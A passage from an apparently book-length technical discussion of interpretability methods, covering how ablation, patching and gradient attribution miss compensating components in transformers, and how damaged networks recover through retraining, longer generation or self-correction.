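Removing one head at a time gives A and B an importance of zero, although the output depends entirely on them. Their role can be detected only by removing both, as with two brain regions that can replace each other. But GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, and testing every pair would still miss a function that any one of three heads can perform.

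Gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a component changes very slightly, do no better here. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, build the gate in a one-layer transformer with this rule:

output = 1 − max(0, 1 − (A + B))

With both heads at 1, the sum is 2. A small change to either head leaves the output at exactly 1, so both gradients are zero.

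### Removing a part or restoring it

Activation patching compares a network's runs on two texts, such as a sentence from the name task and an altered version with three unrelated names. The usual test is an ablation called noising, which replaces one component's output on the original text with its output on the altered text. Denoising instead runs the network on the altered text and restores one component's output from the original text.

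Chen and colleagues compare the OR gate with an AND gate, which needs both heads, and an adder, which sums their outputs. If each head gives 1 on the original text and 0 on the altered text, the tests give these results for head A:

| Constructed example | Effect of removing A | Effect of restoring A |
|---|---|---|
| OR gate | 0 | 1 |
| AND gate | 1 | 0 |
| Adder | 1 | 1 |

Restoring A detects its role in the OR gate because B is off in the altered run and can't compensate for A. The same test misses A's role in the AND gate, where A has no effect without B.

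Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two tests differ by an interaction term, which measures how far a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network:

effect of removing = effect of restoring + interaction

interaction = original output − output with only A restored − output with only A removed + altered output

This is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the OR gate, +1 for the AND gate, and 0 for the adder.

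They measured these effects in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 pairs of sentences from the name task. The figures below are changes in the difference between the two names' logits, with each head's rank among the model's 144 heads in brackets.

| Name mover | Effect of restoring | Effect of removing | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | 2.58 (1st) | 0.29 (12th) | −2.28 |
| Layer 9, head 6 | 1.09 (2nd) | −0.47 (142nd) | −1.56 |
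| Layer 10, head 0 | 0.82 (3rd) | 0.38 (10th) | −0.44 |

The second of these heads seems to be among the most harmful in the network when the researchers judge heads by removing them. Restoring each head instead ranks the name movers in the top three places, but it misses most of the nine heads that detect the repeated name or help pass on that information. The altered sentence contains no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads doesn't give the others the information they need. All nine rank in the top 26, the size of the known circuit, when the researchers remove heads, but only one does when they restore them.

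A negative interaction doesn't show which component is compensating. The four backup heads that behave much like name movers all have negative interactions, but for three of them, the effect of removal hardly changed once the name movers were gone. For another backup, head 2 in layer 10, the effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31. Measuring these changes required removing the heads together.

Groups of heads can interact too. Removing the circuit's 26 heads reduced the gap between the names by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads reduced it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit add 1.44 to the gap when the circuit is working and subtract about 1.08 when it has been removed. A researcher who tested them only in the intact network would conclude that they help.

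The interaction is small when the two texts are very similar or when the later layers respond almost linearly. On a task where the only change to the text was making a singular word plural, the two rankings correlated at 0.996. On the name task with unrelated names, they correlated at 0.51 in GPT-2 Small and 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium. Researchers often test attribution methods on small transformers compiled from known programs, but in 99 of 129 such programs the interaction was practically zero for every component, so a method could pass these tests and still fail on a trained model.

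Measuring each component's interaction takes about twice as many runs as ordinary patching. The number of possible group interactions doubles with each added component, so nobody can measure them all in a large model.

### Sorting connections into gates

Chen and colleagues use the difference between the two tests to classify the connections between components. They search for the most important connections once by noising and once by denoising, and keep the same number of connections each time. They label a connection "AND" if it appears only in the noising results, "OR" if it appears only in the denoising results, and "adder" if it appears in both.

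They tried this on three tasks in GPT-2 Small with three existing search methods. Removing a circuit found by the combined search damaged the model more than removing an equally large circuit found by noising alone, so the combined search had missed fewer alternative routes. It also found more consistent circuits when repeated from different random starting points. On the name task, the connections into an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same function, while those into an AND gate usually came from heads with different functions. This supports reading OR gates as places where components can replace each other.

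Running two searches takes roughly twice as much computation as running one, but far less than testing every combination. The labels depend on where each search stops, however. If the noising search keeps many more connections than the denoising search, the method mislabels adder connections as AND. A partly compensated connection can also end up in any of the three groups, depending on the cut-off. Chen and colleagues confirmed that removing a single OR connection has little effect, but this follows partly from the definition, since the noising search had already missed those connections.

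They also acknowledge that their circuits reproduce the model's behaviour no better than circuits found by noising alone. We should expect this, because one working route through an OR gate is enough to reproduce its output. Their circuits are more useful when a researcher wants to disable the behaviour, which requires blocking every route.

### Path patching

Path patching changes the signal along one route and holds the others fixed. The route might run from a head straight to the output, or from one head to a particular later head. McDougall and colleagues used path patching to change only what the negative heads received from the name movers.

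Patching each route separately distinguishes a component's own contribution from the response to its loss. In Rushing and Nanda's example, ablating a head lowered the logit by only 0.2. Patching only the direct route to the output would lower it by 0.5, the head's full direct effect. If the effects add, patching only the routes through later components would raise it by 0.3.

The OR gate is harder because B sends the same signal whether or not A is there. If the researcher patches the route from A and holds B at its original value, the output stays at 1 and A still seems irrelevant. If the researcher instead holds B at its value on the altered text, A's effect is 1. The formal definition that Vaidyanathan and colleagues reproduce uses the value on the altered text. So a researcher who reports fixing the other routes also needs to report the values.

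The main drawback is the number of routes. GPT-2 Small has 9,504 direct routes from one head to a head in a later layer, not counting routes through an MLP or through several heads.

### AtP\* and GradDrop

Even testing components one at a time can be too expensive. On a text of 1,024 tokens, a Chinchilla model with 70 billion parameters has about 2.7 billion neuron activations to test, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*. They study attribution patching, which estimates every removal effect from two forward passes and one backward pass, the calculation that produces the gradients:

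estimated effect = (output on altered text − output on original text) × gradient

The estimate can fail badly when compensation nearly cancels a component's direct effect. Suppose removing a head directly lowers the logit by 1 and later components restore 0.9, so the true change is −0.1. If the gradient overestimates the restoration by 10 per cent, giving 0.99, the estimated change is −0.01 and the head looks a tenth as important as it is.

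Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP\*, includes a step called GradDrop to prevent this. It repeats the estimate once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. It then adds up the sizes of the estimates, ignoring their signs, and divides by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the network has four layers, the head is in the first, and all the compensation happens in the third:

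| Blocked layer | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| First (the head's own) | 0 |
| Second | −0.01 |
| Third | −1 |
| Fourth | −0.01 |

The score is 1.02 / 3 = 0.34, so the head is no longer easy to overlook. This is well above the true change of 0.1, but AtP\* is meant to produce a shortlist that researchers then check by ordinary patching. The benefit shrinks in deeper networks. With 40 layers, the same head would score only about 0.035.

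In Pythia-12B, on a factual prompt about a city, GradDrop found the most important neurons that the simpler method had missed. It helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to occur only on particular prompts. GradDrop needs an extra backward pass for each layer, though reusing intermediate results can roughly halve the added computation.

AtP\* can't solve the OR gate, because the gradient is zero whichever layer the researcher blocks. It is designed to approximate the effect of removing one component, which is also zero here, so in a sense it isn't meant to solve it. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that measuring this effect undervalues components whose loss the network compensates for, and they expect GradDrop to correct the problem only in part.

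Gong and colleagues' results suggest that comparing scores with and without the name movers helps identify backup heads more than improving the gradient estimate does. GradDrop was the best of the attribution methods that used only the intact network, but it ranked backup heads above other heads 66.5 per cent of the time, only 1.5 percentage points more often than plain attribution patching. When they used the difference between GradDrop scores calculated with and without the name movers, the figure rose to 93.8 per cent.

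### When gradients and ablations disagree

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) compared gradients with ablations in four-layer transformers trained to reverse or sort lists of numbers. These gradients, unlike those in attribution patching, measured how sensitive the model's error was to small changes in each component's weights. On reversal, the ranking by gradient had an average correlation of 0.72 with the ranking by ablation. On sorting, the average was 0.27, and in one of the ten networks the correlation was −0.18.

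In the sorting networks, heads in the second layer often had large gradients but little effect when ablated. Heads in the last layer often showed the opposite pattern. Ye describes the first group as overvalued by gradients. Ablating one of these overvalued components lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, but ablating them together lowered it by 43.8.

Ye reports this as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict, but that figure compares the joint drop with the average single drop instead of the sum of the single drops. The ten networks contained 35 overvalued heads. If the joint test removed all of them, the single drops would add up to about 11 points per network, and the joint drop would be closer to four times that sum. The joint drop also ranged from 10 to 73 points across networks.

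Even a fourfold excess shows that these components can compensate for one another. It also casts doubt on the claim that the gradients were wrong. When Ye removed two supposedly overvalued components from the sorting networks, accuracy fell by 25.4 points, compared with 13.9 for two supposedly undervalued ones, though the results varied widely. On sorting, then, the large gradients may have correctly identified components that were important as a group, which ablating them one at a time failed to show. Something other than compensation could also explain the layer pattern, since gradients were generally larger in earlier layers.

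### What to put in a component's place

All ablation results also depend on the replacement value. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can harm the model. Deletion removes information about the current text, while spoofing supplies false information, either by making the model treat the text as a different one or by creating a combination of signals that never occurred in training. For example, if a name mover's output is replaced with its output from a sentence about Alice, later layers lose the name Mary and also receive evidence for Alice.

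To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the component's output with one constant for all texts in the task. They choose the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the intact model's. They start from the component's average output and adjust it by gradient descent, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

Because the constant is the same for every text, it carries no information about the current one. If another uninformative replacement does more damage, the extra damage must come from spoofing. For the median component on the name task in GPT-2 Small, the damage from optimal ablation was this share of the damage from other methods:

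| Usual replacement | Optimal ablation's damage as a share |
|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% |
| Average output | 33.0% |
| Output on another text | 17.7% |

By this reasoning, about 89 per cent of the measured effect of setting a typical component to zero came from giving the rest of the model misleading input. The true share could be higher, since even the best constant may be slightly misleading. Ahmad and colleagues' dose scale describes a similar problem, in which a replacement can push a signal past zero and into its opposite.

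Optimal ablation requires a separate optimisation for each component and task. Replacing a component's output with its output on a matched sentence with different names takes less computation, and for the median component it did only slightly more damage than optimal ablation. But closely matched texts can cause this method to miss important components. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the two names instead of using unrelated ones, all four induction heads dropped out of the top 26 by removal effect, including one that had ranked second with unrelated names.

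Optimal ablation does not remove compensation either. It measures how well the rest of the model can do without the component's information, so it favours a constant that lets any substitutes work well. If the OR gate were on for every text in the task, the best constants for A and B would keep it on, and removing both heads would not hurt performance. The heads would be active on every text, but their activity would carry no information about which text the model was reading.

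### Role and need

Some of these methods estimate what a component contributes, and others estimate how much the network needs it. They can give A in the OR gate very different scores:

| Method | What it estimates | Score for A |
|---|---|---|
| Removing A | The network's need for A while everything else works | 0 |
| Restoring A | What A can do while the rest processes the altered text | 1 |
| Path patching | A's contribution along a chosen route | 0 or 1, depending on B's fixed value |
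| AtP\* | A fast approximation to the need for A | 0 |
| Optimal ablation | The need for the information in A's output | 0 |
| Conditional co-ablation | How much the need for A grows once a chosen set is gone | 1 if the set is B |

Chen and colleagues' method keeps the two searches separate, so it can label A's connection "OR" instead of giving it a score. Averaging the effects of removing and restoring A would give 0.5 for both gates, although the network can do without A in the OR gate but not in the AND gate. Any single score has this problem, because a component's role and how much the network depends on it can vary independently.

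How necessary a component is also depends on which others are missing. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiment, removing the negative head in layer 10 from the intact network widened the gap between the right and wrong names by 1.25. Removing it widened the gap by only 0.62 when one of the heads that pass information to the name movers was already gone, and narrowed the gap by 0.27 when the name movers were gone.

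## Retraining and longer runs

Most of the network experiments so far measured a single forward pass with frozen weights. Unlike a network in these experiments, an animal with a brain lesion has connections that can change, and it can keep working on a task after something goes wrong. Researchers can test these two advantages separately in a damaged network, either by retraining it or by keeping its weights frozen while it reads or writes many tokens.

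### Recovery training

In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) ablated a quarter of the filters (units that each detect one visual pattern) in one layer of VGG-19, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The layer was one of the two where ablation did the most harm. They then retrained the network on its original 1.2 million images, with all the layers before the damaged one frozen.

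After one epoch of retraining (one pass through the training images), accuracy was within 1 percentage point of the original. In one layer, the accuracy lost immediately after damage had varied by up to 30 points between damaged copies, but this made little difference to the recovery. Meyes and colleagues also repeated the damage and retraining until about 80 per cent of a layer's filters were gone, and accuracy still returned to within 4 points of the original.

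A researcher who tested the network only after retraining would conclude that these filters hardly mattered. A late test after a brain lesion can mislead in the same way, but the causes of recovery may differ. Unlike homeostatic plasticity, retraining uses the correct answers at every step, so it resembles rehabilitation more than the finches' recovery of their song without practice. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) damages a language model to imitate aphasia, then retrains it on dialogue as a counterpart to speech therapy.

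### Where a removed concept returns

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) looked for where a lost function reappears. They trained three language models from 2019 (DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2) to find names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked each model's neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model. The scores below combine the share of the names that a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

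| Model and neurons removed | Before | Right after | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost nearly all of its ability and regained 98 per cent of what it had lost within two epochs. With about 15,000 training sentences in batches of eight, that is roughly 3,700 weight updates.

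The DistilGPT2 results are harder to interpret. Removing random neurons did far more damage than removing the supposed place-name neurons, so the ranking apparently missed many of the neurons this model relied on. The model also ended above its original score in both cases, which suggests that some of the gain came from ordinary further learning. The researchers could have measured how much by giving an undamaged copy the same extra training.

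After retraining, the neurons most selective for place names were distributed differently across the layers. In DistilBERT, the share in the last layer fell from 22 to 9 per cent, and the share in layer 4 rose from 14 to 20 per cent. DistilGPT2 showed a similar shift towards the middle layers, and in GPT-2 the neurons became more evenly spread.

Neurons that took on place names had often responded to related words before. One DistilBERT neuron originally responded strongly to "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After eight epochs, its five strongest words were "Maltese", "Malaysian", "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Nordic". Lo and colleagues caution that the relationship between old and new responses is loose. A response to place names doesn't prove that the retrained model uses that neuron to find them. To test this, the researchers would have to ablate the newly selective neurons, much as O'Shea's group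 disrupted the second premotor cortex, and check whether the score falls again.

If the original components are still there, they can regain their old roles. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), researchers damaged a model by training it on corrupted examples, then retrained it on clean data. One of its tasks was to complete a range of years with a later year. After three epochs of retraining, an attention head that had dropped out of the circuit for this task rejoined it, with an attention pattern similar to its original one, and an MLP returned to its earlier behaviour. This is closer to true recovery by the stroke researchers' definition, but it was possible only because the corrupted training had altered the components without removing them.

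### What retraining fails to restore

Engineers often prune language models so that they need fewer computing resources, then fine-tune them to regain some of the lost performance. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) fits a curve to the decline in performance as researchers prune more of a model. A larger exponent means a steeper decline. Fine-tuning reduced the exponent from about 0.73 to 0.47 for predicting ordinary text, but it helped much less with answering questions.

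The study suggests that pruning removes specific mechanisms for retrieving knowledge, and that fine-tuning does not easily rebuild them. The training text may also matter, because the researchers fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles, which gave the models direct practice at predicting text but not at answering questions.

*PASER* (2025), a method for choosing fine-tuning data, has a similar limit. If pruning has effectively removed the pathways for an ability, that ability improves little, whatever the quality or quantity of the data. Models usually recover better after lighter pruning, but not always. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026), a Qwen coding model with 1.5 billion parameters did better after fine-tuning when it had lost 10 or 15 per cent of the units targeted for pruning than when it had lost 5 per cent.

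These studies measure the score before and after retraining but mostly don't trace how the model recovered. Retraining also changes weights throughout the network, as it did when researchers trained GPT-2 to work without layer normalization. A second ablation would then test a different network.

### What a longer text makes possible

A single forward pass has no loop, but a model with frozen weights can try again if it generates more than one token. Each token it generates becomes part of its input, so a result from the last layer returns to the first, and every layer can respond to it. Through attention, the model can also use activations stored from earlier tokens when it processes later ones.

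Suppose a model normally multiplies 17 by 24 in one pass and writes 408. If an ablation disrupts this calculation, the model might still write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then add them. It would reach the same answer by a different method, with the same weights. Within one pass, it could switch methods only if the components that still worked could already compute the whole answer another way.

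To imitate a permanent lesion, a researcher has to ablate a head at every token. If they ablate it only while the model computes one token, the intact network computes the next token and may redo the computation that the ablation removed.

### Recovering from a damaged prompt

A long prompt may contain enough spare information to make up for damage. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, corrupted the input and left the network intact. They trained two small transformers without MLPs, one with 4 layers and one with 10, to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. During testing, they replaced 10 to 90 per cent of the numbers, in some tests with zeros.

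The 10-layer model still gave the right next number 94.9 per cent of the time with a tenth of the numbers set to zero. Garg and Beck then disabled heads in one layer at a time by making them attend equally to all available positions. The table gives the results of disabling all eight heads in a layer, averaged over the ten layers.

| Numbers set to zero | Accuracy with all heads working | Accuracy with one layer's heads disabled |
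|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.9% | 95.3% |
| 30% | 67.0% | 65.0% |
| 50% | 22.6% | 22.5% |

The researchers conclude that recovery doesn't depend on any particular group of heads within a layer. The averages support this, at least for mild corruption, where even one indispensable layer would have lowered the average noticeably. But the averages don't show whether other layers compensated or the disabled heads had contributed little to begin with. The intervention was also fairly mild, because a head that attends equally to all earlier positions still passes on their average.

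Garg and Beck call the recovery spontaneous because the models saw only clean sequences in training. But they trained both models with dropout, which may have helped the models tolerate missing information.

They also tested five larger language models, from Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters to Qwen3 with 32 billion. They deleted, replaced or misspelled words in questions, or inserted irrelevant sentences, at corruption levels from 10 to 100 per cent. Accuracy fell as corruption increased, and deletion and replacement lowered it the most. The answer options in the two multiple-choice tasks stayed intact, so a model could sometimes have picked the right one without reconstructing the question.

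To see where the damage mattered, Garg and Beck ran the corrupted prompt and restored activations from the clean run, one position at a time. In the first layer of the 10-layer model, restoring a corrupted position changed the correct logit about 20 times as much as restoring a clean one. By the fourth or fifth layer, clean positions had the larger effect, and in late layers nearly all of the effect was at the final position. The larger models showed a similar shift. We should expect some shift like this in any transformer, because the information for the answer has to reach the final position, so we can't identify a repair mechanism from the shift alone.

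When the 10-layer model answered correctly, its activity at the final position stayed close to the clean run's, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95. When it failed, the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the last layer. The similar final state suggests that the model recovered the usual result, but it may have used a different computation to do so.

Retraining extended the 10-layer model's recovery. Before fine-tuning, its accuracy fell to 50 per cent when 40 per cent of the numbers in a sequence were set to zero. After fine-tuning on sequences with half their numbers set to zero, its accuracy fell to 50 per cent only when 90 per cent were set to zero. Fine-tuning hardly changed its accuracy on clean sequences.

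All of this recovery happened while the models processed the prompt. The small models produced a single number and the larger ones at most 32 tokens, which left little room to detect a mistake and start again.

### Correcting an answer during steering

Activation steering pushes a model towards a topic by adding a fixed vector to its residual stream. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain something and steered them towards an unrelated topic at every token as they wrote. They adjusted the steering strength until first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average.

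In one case, Llama 3.3 70B had to explain how to calculate probabilities while the researchers steered it towards body positions. It first wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. Another language model scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75. The second attempt contained a stray reference to a law of optics, so the steering still had some effect.

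Of Llama 3.3 70B's steered answers, 7.4 per cent included a restart, and 3.8 per cent both included a restart and improved. For four smaller models, the share that restarted and improved was below 1 per cent. The researchers saw no restarts in 7,892 unsteered answers. They counted only explicit restarts, so they left out answers in which a model returned to the topic without saying so.

The model seems to restart in response to the text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it corrected itself 7 to 13.5 per cent of the time, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the steered model in a matched comparison. About 95 per cent of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's. A model can therefore detect the error from the text of its answer, without monitoring its own activations.

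Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain. The researchers took 447 recovered answers and compared the text after the restart with new continuations under the same steering:

| Text under steering | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| New answer from the start | 8.7 |
| Continuation of an on-topic passage of matched length | 30.4 |
| Original text after the restart | 54.5 |

An on-topic passage accounts for about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the wording of the correction or some internal mechanism might account for the rest. Selection might also explain it, because the original answers were included only because they had recovered, whereas the new continuations were included whether or not they did.

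McKenzie and colleagues identified 26 features of the model's activity that differed between on-topic and off-topic answers. Setting them to zero reduced restarts from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent of answers, while ablating random features of similar strength did not reduce successful corrections. This is some evidence that the features contribute to restarts, but they aren't essential, since most restarts remained.

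The steered model first produces a bad answer, then uses it as input for a better one. This differs from the Hydra effect, in which later layers compensate within a single forward pass.

### Wrong steps in written reasoning

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly, introduced an error into one step of its written reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. They sorted the results by whether the model ignored the error, explicitly corrected it, or followed it to a wrong answer.

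| Task | Ignored | Corrected | Followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| Knowledge questions | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Harder reasoning | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The split between ignored and corrected errors is unreliable, because the share labelled "ignored" ranged from 4 to 89 per cent depending on the instructions given to the language model that sorted the answers. The share of errors that were followed is much more reliable, and it depended strongly on the task. Altered numbers led to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time in school mathematics but 64.5 per cent of the time in a harder arithmetic task.

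*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) also reports recovery within one answer, after another model introduced an error near the beginning of a mathematical solution. But models don't always recover, even from errors in their own reasoning. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), when wrong steps were placed in reasoning that a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters had just written, the model followed them 69 per cent of the time. It followed them about as often when the reasoning came from elsewhere (63 per cent).

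### A different method or only the same answer

The school mathematics results, in which Gemma reached the right answer despite an error in a written step, come closest to strategy substitution. If Gemma normally used that step, it must have found another way to the answer. But it may never have needed the step, in which case nothing replaced it. Correct answers alone can't show which explanation is right. Jia and Mu favour the second and describe the written reasoning on easy tasks as decorative.

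None of these studies shows that a network changed strategy after losing a component. Lo and colleagues found that different neurons represented place names after retraining, but the model may still have identified the names by the same cues. McKenzie and colleagues showed that a model can abandon one attempt and begin another, but they scored the attempts' relevance to the question and did not compare the methods the model used.

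A test like the probe trial in the plus-shaped maze could settle the question. In a well-known riddle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents. A model could remember this answer or calculate it. If the total is changed to $1.20, calculation gives 10 cents, memory gives 5, and the common mistake of subtracting $1 from the total gives 20. If an ablation shifted the answer to the altered riddle from 10 cents to 5 but left the answer to the original unchanged, that would be good evidence that the model had switched from calculating to remembering.
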